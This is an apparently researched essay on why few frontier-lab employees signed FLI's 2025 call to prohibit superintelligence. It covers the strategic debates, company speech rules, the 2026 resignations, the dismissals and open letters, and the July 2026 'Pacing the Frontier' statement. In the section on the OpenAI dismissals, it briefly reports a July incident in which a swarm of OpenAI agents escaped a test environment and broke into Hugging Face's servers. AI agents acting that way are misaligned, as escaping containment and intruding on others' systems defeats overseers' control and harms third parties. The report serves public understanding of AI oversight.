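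The reader's example was climate change in the United States, where public doubt about human-caused warming grew even as the evidence got stronger, because people's answers had come to depend on which group they belonged to. Another reader found the comparison too American, since climate change is a bipartisan issue in most countries. A third thought polarisation had done limited damage only because the climate problem turned out to be easier to solve without much government intervention than people had feared. If making superintelligence safe needs strong government support, polarisation would matter far more. Most frontier labs are American, so a partisan fight in the United States could harm AI policy more than it harmed climate policy. FLI did at least guard against this by recruiting both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

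Tegmark's defenders replied that vague unity also does harm. When people who want to build superintelligence and people who want to prevent it both call their work "AI safety", a politician who hears that the safety community supports a policy can't tell which group is speaking. One defender compared the lab side to the statisticians who disputed that smoking causes cancer, and thought that calling the statisticians' position nuanced would have hidden that they were taking part in a conflict. But the comparison assumes that the lab side is wrong. Researchers had overwhelming data on smokers, while nobody has comparable evidence about what happens when a careful company builds superintelligence.

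The division's biggest problem is that it leaves out a common position. The reader who complained that Tegmark didn't understand them wanted global coordination, safety research in case coordination fails, and no unilateral stop by a relatively responsible developer. If one careful company stops, its competitors continue, and it may lose whatever influence it had over them. Another researcher had given up advancing AI capabilities about ten years earlier and still couldn't tell whether this had slowed anything down, since the ideas they never pursued might have come to nothing anyway. They doubted that Anthropic would clearly improve matters by stopping alone.

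This position is a good objection to Tegmark's two camps but a poor reason not to sign, because the 2025 statement calls for a prohibition that would apply to everyone. A member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, described an imaginary Anthropic employee who takes seriously the company's own "pessimistic scenario", in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. The member thought this person could reasonably sign without joining either camp, and wanted to cooperate with such people. At least six Anthropic employees did sign. But Tegmark had said publicly what signing showed about a person, which made it harder to sign without seeming to join a side.

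Some people wanted to divide the opponents of racing further, into those who never want superintelligence and those who want to wait until it is safe. Others replied that both groups would recommend the same actions for now, so they can postpone the disagreement until there is a moratorium. That argument could also apply to many people who hold the position Tegmark left out, since they too want an international agreement.

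### Plan 1 and Plan 2

A reply to Tegmark, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, classifies the work rather than the people doing it. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international agreement and build aligned superintelligence later, under better conditions. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible even if the race continues. Someone who thinks Plan 1 would be safer can still work on Plan 2 because an agreement seems unrealistic, and someone working on Plan 1 can be glad that others are preparing for its failure.

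The writer, who works on Plan 1 and is pessimistic about alignment, argues that people who have more hope for Plan 2 should often support Plan 1 too, because Plan 2 gets far more money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan 2 is four times as promising but has 20 times the funding, and that each doubling of a plan's funding adds value in proportion to the plan's promise. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to promise divided by funding, so a dollar does five times as much good in Plan 1. Signing takes almost no money or time, so the case for it is stronger still, unless it damages Plan 2.

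Signing could cost the safety field allies and influence if labs stopped listening to people who sign. Pursuing safety within the race can also undermine efforts to stop it. One commenter argued that people who give up on stopping the race and trust their own ability to align AI have a reason to go faster, so that they reach superintelligence first. A talented researcher who joins a lab to make it safer may also help it compete.

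The writer suspects that some people at the labs mainly want status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely, and that people with better motives become reluctant to support Plan 1 after spending time around them. This is plausible, but the writer offers no evidence of how common it is, and anyone could make a similar accusation against campaigners, who also have friends and reputations. In the comments, one reader listed ten biases that might draw people to Plan 2, including wanting to be important and not wanting to look weird to friends. But others in the discussion had met researchers who understood the arguments for pessimism and sincerely rejected some of them. Those researchers might think, for example, that people can keep AI correctable by limiting how capable it gets, or that a pause would create a stifling bureaucracy.

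At the end of the post, the writer asks anyone who thinks Plan 1 would be harmful to compare an international stop with what happens by default. The writer rules out the objection that a badly implemented plan would lead to secret government races, which is what the OpenAI employee feared from the 2025 statement. In a footnote, the writer concedes that the plan is underspecified, and that people who think some versions are good and others worse than nothing shouldn't simply declare support or opposition. Many of those who declined to sign could say the same about FLI's statement.

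### After the pause letter

The best-known claim that a public statement did harm is about FLI's 2023 pause letter. Mowshowitz declined to sign it but was at first happy that it existed. By 2025 he considered that a mistake. He argued on thezvi that the letter had weakened the extinction statement that followed two months later, and that people had used it for years as "a club with which to browbeat or mock" anyone who warned about advanced AI. They claimed that anyone who gave such warnings must have wanted a pause in 2023 or want one now, which he said was usually false.

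If he is right, a call for a strong measure can hurt people who never signed it. A researcher who wants only safety testing may have to begin meetings by explaining that they don't want to halt AI. But this is one well-informed blogger's impression, and nobody can observe how opponents would have behaved without the letter. They might have used the extinction statement or Yudkowsky's TIME article instead. Sriram Krishnan called even the 2025 statement a "Stop AI" letter, though it didn't ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI.

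The fate of a California bill suggests that modest demands don't protect the field much either. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* describes how people in AI safety used to say that calling for a pause would alienate potential supporters, so the field should settle for nudges. In 2024 they tried a nudge, Senate Bill 1047. It applied only to very large or costly models, clarified what reasonable care meant for their developers, and added some fairly simple requirements. It still met fierce opposition, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

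One LessWrong commenter drew the opposite lesson from SB 1047. In the commenter's view, the bill's opponents had told plenty of lies about it and had won. The commenter was glad that PauseAI existed, but thought that anyone who publicly supports a pause, even while offering to negotiate, gives opponents an easy quotation. Opponents can then tell legislators that this person wants to destroy America's main technological advantage. The commenter thought a request for basic reporting and transparency was much harder to attack.

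Both lessons seem partly right. Opponents will exaggerate whatever the field asks for, so moderation doesn't guarantee success. But a false accusation is easier to answer than a true one. If a researcher testifies for a transparency bill after signing a call for a ban, an industry lobbyist can accurately say that the witness wants to go much further. This matters most for the few people who regularly advise governments, and much less for a university researcher who never meets a legislator.

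Dean Ball had warned more generally against negative polarisation, in which people oppose a policy because they dislike its supporters. Mowshowitz agreed this was a danger and thanked Ball for the warning. But he thought some people were deliberately using it as a threat, telling safety advocates that if they spoke about extinction, their opponents would have no choice but to fight every effort to reduce the risk. Mowshowitz refused to keep quiet on those terms, and giving in would also teach people that such threats work.

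### Saving political capital for a crisis

Some of the researchers who turned down Ishual's earlier statement wanted to save the field's political capital until after a catastrophe. The forecaster and researcher Carl Shulman had made a more careful version of this argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said a pause would help most at a pivotal point when AI is improving extremely fast. Pushing for one too early might make agreement harder to get then, because people might have grown tired of the idea or made up their minds against it.

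A reader of thezvi thought the public was already tired after about 20 years of hearing that one thing or another was about to destroy the world. The reader expected people to ignore warnings about AI until it caused a catastrophe that even those who didn't follow AI blogs would notice.

In reply to Shulman's argument, a pause campaigner on the Effective Altruism Forum said that nobody can time a demand so precisely. The campaigner argued that after an accident, people will turn to a pause only if they already know the idea and think it would have prevented what happened. The campaigner added that ideas become more acceptable as people get used to them, and was especially dismissive of the claim that the field would get only one chance.

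In Shulman's argument, campaigning uses up support, while the campaigner expects it to build support. The campaigner is probably closer to the truth about public opinion, since people need time to get used to an unfamiliar policy. Shulman's worry applies better to personal credibility, because a minister who has heard the same adviser predict disaster three times may stop taking the adviser's calls. However, FLI's statement doesn't predict when superintelligence will arrive, so its signers can't be proved wrong by a missed date as a forecaster could.

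Public statements also show safety researchers what their colleagues support. Suppose a frightening incident happens and a government has two weeks to respond. If most safety researchers privately favour stopping but each believes the others don't, officials will hear a hundred cautious and contradictory opinions. If the researchers have already said publicly what they would support, officials can act on it at once. So even someone who thinks a ban is impossible before a crisis has a reason to speak before one. But in those two weeks, knowing that researchers support a vague demand would be less useful than having an agreed plan, and the 2025 statement did not provide one.

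The autumn of 2026 provided a partial test. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, partly because chief executives of frontier labs called for a slowdown. In the same month, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to prohibit superintelligence.

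FLI's early call for a ban had therefore not exhausted the public's interest or stopped lab leaders from asking for a slowdown less than a year after they declined to sign. That counts against the strongest version of the argument for waiting, but it doesn't show that the 2025 statement helped. Coxon's resignation and the rapid improvement of AI might have had the same effect without it, and in early December the labs were still arguing about how to measure a limit.

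Not everyone has to use the same strategy. Political campaigners distinguish an inside game, working with companies and officials to get modest changes, from an outside game, putting public pressure on them to do more. A campaigner who has described AI safety in these terms thinks the two can help each other and that the field has badly neglected the outside game. On this view, a researcher who advises a lab might sensibly stay off the list while hoping that others sign. But if every well-placed person does this, politicians will see no alarm inside the labs, as Nate Soares feared.

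### Allies outside the labs

The signer who objected to FLI's email about taking "our future back from Big Tech" had signed only a day earlier. The phrase isn't in the statement, but signers can't control how a campaign uses their names. Someone with friends or colleagues at a large technology company therefore has to judge the organisers as well as the statement.

A 2026 LessWrong post, *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, takes this complaint much further. It argues that when activists describe groups as enemies, they make those groups more likely to act like enemies and less likely to look for a deal. The writer's main example is a message in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, that AI company leaders would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. Some commenters replied that people may need to be told when a group already treats them as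 an enemy, and that softening an honest opinion to avoid conflict distorts the truth. Another warned that calling AI researchers evil drives away the people campaigners want to persuade. FLI's sentence is mild by these standards, since it doesn't name a company or question anyone's motives.

Language that puts off lab employees may attract other people. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include FLI and PauseAI, but also the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Unlike the AI safety field, unions and churches have members in every electoral district. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety and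 anger into political action. But such allies have their own priorities, such as protecting jobs, and may lose interest in a policy that deals only with extinction.

Close ties to the labs can also damage a researcher's credibility. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered commentators who suspected that the labs' warnings were a trick to raise their share prices or get rules that would shut out smaller competitors. He considered this clearly false, partly because experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. His defence would have been weaker if the independent experts had all stayed quiet to keep on good terms with the labs.

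### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released an open letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The letter accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite the company's own warnings that people might lose control of such systems or that a few might gain too much power from them, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

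The organisers' accusations concern Anthropic's own conduct. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that they accused the company of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) also contrasts the company's safety "branding" with what it calls a reckless attempt to consolidate power. After Coxon's resignation, an Anthropic spokesperson had answered similar criticism in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, saying that the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks.

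In 2023 the same nonprofit persuaded Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to sign its extinction statement. Three and a half years later it was campaigning against his company. Relations between some safety advocates and at least one frontier lab had clearly become much worse, but none of the three accusations concerns the 2025 statement, so this isn't evidence that the statement was to blame. Researchers who had stayed off FLI's list to preserve good relations did not prevent the quarrel.

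The letter does support one fear about the wider campaign, that it would turn on the developers with the best reputation for safety. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and signed the letter, defends this choice of target in *Anthropic delenda est* (Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed"). Elmore calls Anthropic perhaps the most insidious AI company because it has popularised the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it. Someone who thinks a relatively responsible developer should stay in the race would strongly disagree, and might regret having helped a movement that now treats that developer as its main opponent.

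Soares, who also signed, is more open to that view. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he isn't confident whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that a company that takes on this responsibility must also do everything in its power to change the circumstances that force it to race. A developer that won't stop unless others do could meet this standard by pressing hard for an agreement, but Soares doesn't think Anthropic has done enough.

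The letter's signers are an unusual coalition. Tegmark and Soares signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything". Such a group can damage a company's reputation, but it is hard to see what law its members could all support. None of the signers named on the letter's website lists a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

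Being associated with safety can also hurt a lab politically. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic told investors in October that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". At the time, the company was also facing criticism from safety advocates who thought it had done too little.

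Some people who signed FLI's statement still speak well of the labs. A few weeks before the letter, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) for taking bold stands at substantial cost and for building a relatively strong, though still inadequate, safety culture. He thought a company could be the best available option and still not be good enough.

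## Were safety staff at frontier labs free to sign?

A month before FLI released its statement, Bagiński and Buteau made a similar request to lab employees. They addressed employees who had joined a lab to make it safer, feared that the race would end in human extinction, and would rather ban AGI than let the race continue. They argued that these employees should say so publicly, in words outsiders could understand. Several lab employees replied, and some explained why they were reluctant.

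### The argument for speaking out

The main reason Bagiński and Buteau gave was the need for common knowledge. A government considering an international agreement would want to know whether AI experts would support one, and it can't count on people who have never said so. Without resigning, an employee could say that they would prefer a coordinated stop and that their job at the lab was a second-best plan in case no stop came. Bagiński and Buteau compared this to the United States, which made clear that it wanted a better arrangement but did not cut its nuclear arsenal alone.

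They also thought a call for a ban should offend employers less than people feared. Safety staff often ask their own company to accept burdens that its competitors avoid. A ban would bind every company, so asking for one is arguably more loyal. Buteau had tried this argument on friends at the labs and reconstructed a typical conversation. The friend accepts the logic but says that "the vibes are all wrong", that they would lose face with colleagues, and finally that they might lose their job. Buteau wrote both sides, so the conversation is weak evidence of what an employer would do, but it does suggest what some employees feared.

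The post also called on staff with influence to press their lab to let employees speak without official retaliation, and to say publicly if it refused. It urged the wider safety community to praise people who join a lab and speak out, and to be "deeply skeptical of the motives" of those who join and stay silent. It added that someone who just wants an interesting job with a good salary would also be expected to stay silent.

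One reader called this last demand a threat by proxy. Another predicted that such a norm would pressure people to say more extreme things than they believed. Buteau denied making a threat and gave the example of someone who takes all the pizza at a conference and gets dirty looks and perhaps a bad reputation. That example rather supports the critics, because dirty looks are also a penalty. Safety staff could face pressure from friends to sign and from colleagues not to, and a decision made to please either friends or an employer is poor evidence of what someone believes.

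### Replies from inside the labs

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, was happy to say again, after saying it many times before, that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone "seems really bad". Gao also wished people could coordinate not to do it. An OpenAI colleague who opposed a ban or pause still supported Gao's speaking out, and thought labs needed a culture in which employees felt free to discuss such things.

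The Anthropic employee who favoured a global moratorium regularly said so inside the company and didn't find that it hurt them much socially, but wouldn't expect the same at other labs. Another commenter supported some form of global ban or pause and had said so many times in conversation, but had apparently never written it publicly.

Readers disagreed about how much Gao had said. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with Gao's comment but thought it much weaker than what the post wanted. Someone could agree that coordination would be nice in theory while opposing any government ban or expecting researchers to solve alignment in time. Other readers took the word "before" to imply that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely now and that the race should therefore stop. Buteau thought the comment was quite good but fell short of everything the post had asked for.

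Like Gao's comment, the 2025 statement says what should happen first, but it calls for a prohibition, whereas Gao expressed a wish. A lab employee could therefore be outspoken about the race and still have an honest reason not to sign.

Nanda also doubted that more statements from lab staff would make much difference. Geoffrey Hinton had already called the situation dangerous, and Nanda said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees could be persuaded to publicly ask all companies, including their own, to stop. Even if half of the safety staff did so, he expected the other half to disagree, leaving outsiders with no clear message.

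Nate Soares accepted that 50 might be hard to reach. But he thought even 12 respected people inside one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say, and eventually what the lab's leaders could say. He had also heard from several elected officials who noticed that the labs talked about risk without asking anyone to stop them.

FLI counted fifteen signatures two months later, which fits Nanda's guess about numbers but doesn't show whether so few people could matter. Nanda and Soares disagreed less about tactics. Nanda suggested writing an internal memo or sharing alarming examples of AI behaviour in a company's popular chat channels, and Soares agreed that a serious attempt to change a lab from within was probably worth more than a public statement by a little-known researcher. But an internal memo wouldn't reach the officials Soares had spoken to.

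### Company rules and informal pressure

Nanda gave the most detailed account of how a large company controls what its employees say, and described it as a general model of big companies rather than a policy specific to AI labs. Employees can appear on podcasts or talk to journalists on the record as long as the company trusts them not to produce a damaging headline. The communications department often insists on the right to edit a podcast before its release, and the podcast's makers usually agree because they want to interview other employees later.

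Nanda thought an employee who called the race insane in an interview would probably not lose their job. They would more likely get a warning or stop getting permission to give interviews. They could be fired if they repeatedly went on prominent podcasts against instructions and made inflammatory remarks that embarrassed the company. Nanda considered firing reasonable in that case, since the employee would in effect be running a campaign on the side. Nanda advised the public to assume that anyone who represents a large company is not fully speaking their mind.

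Soares found these rules much more troubling. Companies use their alignment research to justify dangerous work, he argued, so a researcher who is allowed to discuss the research but not the danger helps mislead the public. He suggested that researchers mention in passing, in a friendly tone, that they would rather everyone stopped. If the company objected, he said, they should press it to decide whether it wanted to forbid this, and consider leaving if it did.

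Most of these rules do not cover signing an open letter. Signing does not involve giving an interview, and Nanda said that giving interviews without permission was a much bigger deal than posting something provocative that spread widely online. If he is right, the formal risk of signing was small.

Nanda was more worried about informal consequences. Nanda thought it would be unwise to fire someone for their opinions, because that would create a martyr, but that senior figures might come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them. Nanda was sure this had already happened to some degree, since OpenAI had been through several waves of departures by safety staff and what many people saw as an attempted coup. Leaders would prefer that employees kept quiet, Nanda said, even if they wouldn't stop them from speaking.

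A commenter who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, which was worse at OpenAI. In hindsight, they thought there was often nothing concrete to fear. For a time they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, but they were still scared of making people angry enough to fire them. They had once believed in seeking influence from inside, but had come to think that this achieves little in the long run and may strengthen the taboo against speaking honestly.

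That comment makes it harder to distinguish fear from judgement. A company can truthfully say it has never punished anyone for signing a petition, even when its employees avoid petitions for reasons they can't quite name.

### Two reports about the risk of signing

There is less evidence about the 2025 statement itself, and it is mixed. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025), Tegmark, FLI's president, reported that a man at a top AI company would have signed if he had not feared the professional consequences. An OpenAI employee who had declined to sign replied that colleagues could sign without harm.

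To support the assurance, this employee noted that some OpenAI staff had signed a petition in favour of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, even though OpenAI opposed it. The employee suggested asking those signatories whether they had felt any pushback, and wrote that, to the employee's knowledge, none had.

The precedent is useful because people actually signed against their employer's stated position, and because the employee had no campaign to promote. But someone who disagrees with a statement won't face the consequences of signing it, and may not hear what happened to people who did. SB 1047 was also a much smaller challenge to the business than a ban on superintelligence, which OpenAI was openly trying to build.

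Both reports could be true. Tegmark didn't name the man's company, so the man may not have worked at OpenAI. He could also have sincerely feared something that was never going to happen. Whether his fear was justified hardly matters for explaining who signed, because an unfounded fear deters people from signing just as much.

### Signing if others sign

Tegmark proposed that anyone worried about a backlash email him to say they would sign if enough others from their company did. Each person could choose the number, and he gave 5 and 10 as examples.

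The offer addresses a coordination problem, since nobody will sign if everyone waits for others to go first. A company can easily single out one signatory but would find it awkward to punish a dozen, so each person's risk falls as more people sign.

Suppose twelve employees of one lab agree with the statement. Three will sign if at least two others do, four if at least five others do, and five if at least ten others do. If they can only look at the public list, they see no names and none of them signs. If they all write to Tegmark with their conditions, he can see that signing together would give each of them eleven others, which meets every condition, and all twelve names go on the list.

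The result depends heavily on who takes part. If two of the five most cautious people never write, ten people are left. Each would have nine others, so the three who wanted ten drop out, but the other seven can still sign. If the three boldest people are missing, nobody signs. The five who want ten others drop out, and the remaining four each want five others but have only three.

Employees who were afraid of their employer also had to tell Tegmark, a well-known critic of the labs, in writing that they agreed with him, and trust him to keep it secret. An intermediary with no stake in the campaign might have reassured more people. Tegmark doesn't appear to have published how many people took up the offer.

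FLI's November count gives a rough idea of how many signatures the scheme could have added. By then, six people at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind had signed, so anyone else there who wanted five colleagues to sign with them already had enough. OpenAI had four signatories, one too few. Those at Anthropic and Google DeepMind who still hadn't signed must have wanted more colleagues to join them, not known that the others had signed, or had a different reason.

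The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium had a similar but more drastic condition. They thought their capabilities work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence, but saw the resulting acceleration as a downside. The employee would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way, but stayed because they saw no sign of such a group. They might have learned from a private count whether they were right.

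### Four explanations for the missing names

Even if Tegmark's scheme worked perfectly, it would help only people who already agreed with the statement. Lab staff may also have stayed off the list because they stood to lose money, because people who favour a ban seldom take jobs at labs, or because they thought the statement was wrong.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
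| Fear of reprisal | People speak more freely after leaving, or when colleagues join them | Some employees describe fear; apparently no public case of a lab punishing someone for signing |
| Financial interest | Staff with the most to lose sign least | No public figures on signatories' shares |
| Selection | Recruits already doubt a ban, and people who come to favour one leave | Some employees left over safety; others favour a ban and stay |
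| Sincere disagreement | People with no lab job raise the same objections | Researchers outside the labs raised many of them |

Daniel Kokotajlo signed after leaving OpenAI, which fits the explanation that some current staff didn't sign because they feared reprisal. But people who leave over safety probably disagreed with their employer more than those who stayed, so they would be more likely to sign even if staff faced no risk of reprisal.

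About one Anthropic employee in 930 had signed by November 2025, compared with one in 2,040 at Google DeepMind and one in 2,620 at OpenAI, based on staff totals from July 2026. This fits the Anthropic employee's impression that people face fewer consequences for such views there. It also fits the simpler explanation that Anthropic hires more people who worry about superintelligence. The numbers are so small that a few more signatures at OpenAI would have closed the gap.

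Many lab employees own shares or similar units in their company, and a ban on superintelligence could make these worth far less. Many people at OpenAI have received more of their pay in such units than in salary. Under OpenAI's old terms, departing employees had to sign a general release within 60 days or lose even the units they had already earned, and the release forbade them to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped these terms in 2024 after a public outcry, and several former employees confirmed that it had released them from the agreement. No such rule was in force when FLI published its statement, but people who had worked under it may have remained careful.

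Money gives employees little reason to stay quiet unless they also fear reprisal, in which case it makes the fear worse. Suppose an employee has $10 million in shares, a ban would make them worthless, and one extra signature raises the chance of a ban by one in a million. The expected loss from signing is $10, which would deter nobody. Now suppose that signing also brings a 1% chance of losing a job along with $2 million in unvested shares. The expected loss from that risk is $20,000.

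Money could also affect what people believe. Someone whose fortune depends on a company may, without noticing, find the arguments against a ban more convincing than they otherwise would. This is plausible but very hard to test, since the person would sincerely report that they disagree with the ban. Comparing the views of employees who hold very different amounts of stock might help, but nobody seems to have done so.

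Nanda described a selection effect, though without using the term. Nanda wrote that people who think a ban is the most important thing to push for have little reason to work at a lab, while those who prefer gradual improvements have little reason to do anything that would reduce their influence there. If so, many safety staff who didn't sign had made up their minds before they joined a lab.

Selection could make lab staff much less supportive of a ban than the field as a whole, even if no one pressured them. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers are evenly divided on a ban, and 30% of the opponents but only 10% of the supporters take lab jobs. The labs would then employ 150 opponents and 50 supporters. That is still more than three times as many supporters as the fifteen signatures FLI found. For selection alone to reduce the number to fifteen, supporters would have to be a tenth as likely as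 opponents to take a lab job. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that other factors probably also reduced the number of signatures.

One person at an AI lab wrote on LessWrong that they would probably push a button that magically stopped AI development for ten years, and perhaps one that stopped it for a hundred. They added that neither would be their ideal policy, and that their concern was the long-run future, not company revenue. This person works at a lab despite whatever filter keeps supporters of a ban out, but might still reject FLI's wording.

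The best evidence that lab staff sincerely disagreed with the statement is that people whose employers had no stake in the matter raised the same objections. Most of the researchers who turned down Buteau's earlier statement worked outside the frontier labs, as did Dean Ball. Lab staff could therefore have raised these objections without a hidden motive.

One researcher who replied to Bagiński and Buteau had signed the 2023 pause letter and several later calls for regulation, including one for an AI treaty, so they were willing to take a public position. But they had come to see the 2023 letter as premature, and thought it might be better to pause later, when there was more solid evidence of misalignment and AI systems could do some of the safety research during the pause. Employer pressure does not explain this pattern well, unless it had grown since 2023.

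The explanations also overlap, and no survey could fully separate them. Nanda sincerely believed that speaking out would reduce a researcher's influence because lab leaders dislike it. Their displeasure is part of this reason whether it is called a judgement about strategy or a response to pressure. Buteau replied that if researchers really worked under such conditions, this was a reason to expect less from working inside that lab.

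Disagreement and selection probably explain most of the missing names. Neither explanation requires assuming that staff hid their views, and people with nothing to lose by signing raised the same objections. Fear probably kept some people from signing, but the evidence is one secondhand report and a few descriptions of the mood, which isn't enough to tell whether it was five people or a hundred.

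### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Events in the autumn of 2026 showed more of what lab employees could say. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in early September drew much attention to AI risk, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was not one of the safety staff. He thought that people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, and that those at Anthropic had but were locked in a race because they believed no competitor would act as responsibly.

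Two senior safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept companies building.

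Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. For an employer, that seems an especially bad time for a team leader to say publicly that the product might kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks both said so under their own names, so neither fear nor money silences everyone at Anthropic. Soares had pointed out a year earlier that Hubinger could apparently speak like this and keep working there.

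But Hubinger and Marks were describing the danger, which is a smaller step than calling for a ban. Anthropic's chief executive had signed the 2023 extinction statement, so an employee who warns of extinction is close to the company's official position. So the two researchers' posts are better evidence that Anthropic staff could talk about risk than that they could campaign against the company's plans. Senior staff like them also have more protection than new recruits.

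The reaction to Coxon's posts bears on the argument between Soares and Nanda. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders responded that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity's future, and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Soares had predicted that politicians would pay attention when insiders spoke. But Sanders already wanted AI regulation, and Coxon made news partly by resigning, which someone who signs a petition and stays in their job doesn't do.

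### The dismissals at OpenAI

Three weeks later, at the start of October, reports emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which a swarm of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

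OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the decision to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI did not publish details of what each person had done.

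The researchers rejected this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the allegations in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. According to the letter, Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to act. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. They wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies, with senior managers' knowledge, on commitments to ensure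 that AI models can be monitored, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three denied leaking information to the press about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules said at the time. The accounts don't contradict each other on every point. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so an employee could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule as the company later understood it.

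Neither Coxon's resignation nor these dismissals concerned the 2025 statement. Both came almost a year after FLI published it, so they can't explain why anyone didn't sign that autumn. The dispute at OpenAI was also about sharing information with outsiders, and signing a public petition reveals nothing confidential. Even if everything the researchers say is true, OpenAI wouldn't necessarily punish an employee for signing.

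The dismissals at OpenAI may affect who signs the next statement. Korbak and colleagues warned that when a company suddenly dismisses people for conduct that seemed normal a month earlier, everyone else has to guess what is allowed. Wang went further and told remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. An employee who hears this and knows nothing more has reason to be careful, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is true.

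The letter asked OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to explain clearly how they may work with outside safety groups. A year earlier, Bagiński and Buteau had wanted a similar promise from every lab, that employees could publicly support a ban without official retaliation. A company would give up little by making such a promise if, as the OpenAI employee believed, nobody would suffer for signing.

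## Why did many lab employees sign a different statement in July 2026?

Korbak, Wang and Balesni signed a public statement about slowing AI down two months before OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI endorsed the statement too. The three were among 1,134 AI company employees who had signed by the end of 28 July 2026, the day it came out. In November 2025, FLI had found that only fifteen staff at the three leading labs had signed its own statement.

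### The request

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) consists of two short paragraphs and a one-sentence request. The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see "a real risk" that AI would then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow the whole frontier together.

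They therefore ask the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask anyone to slow down now, and they don't describe the tools.

Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* interpreted the statement as a request for a verifiable brake on AI development. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

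### Who signed

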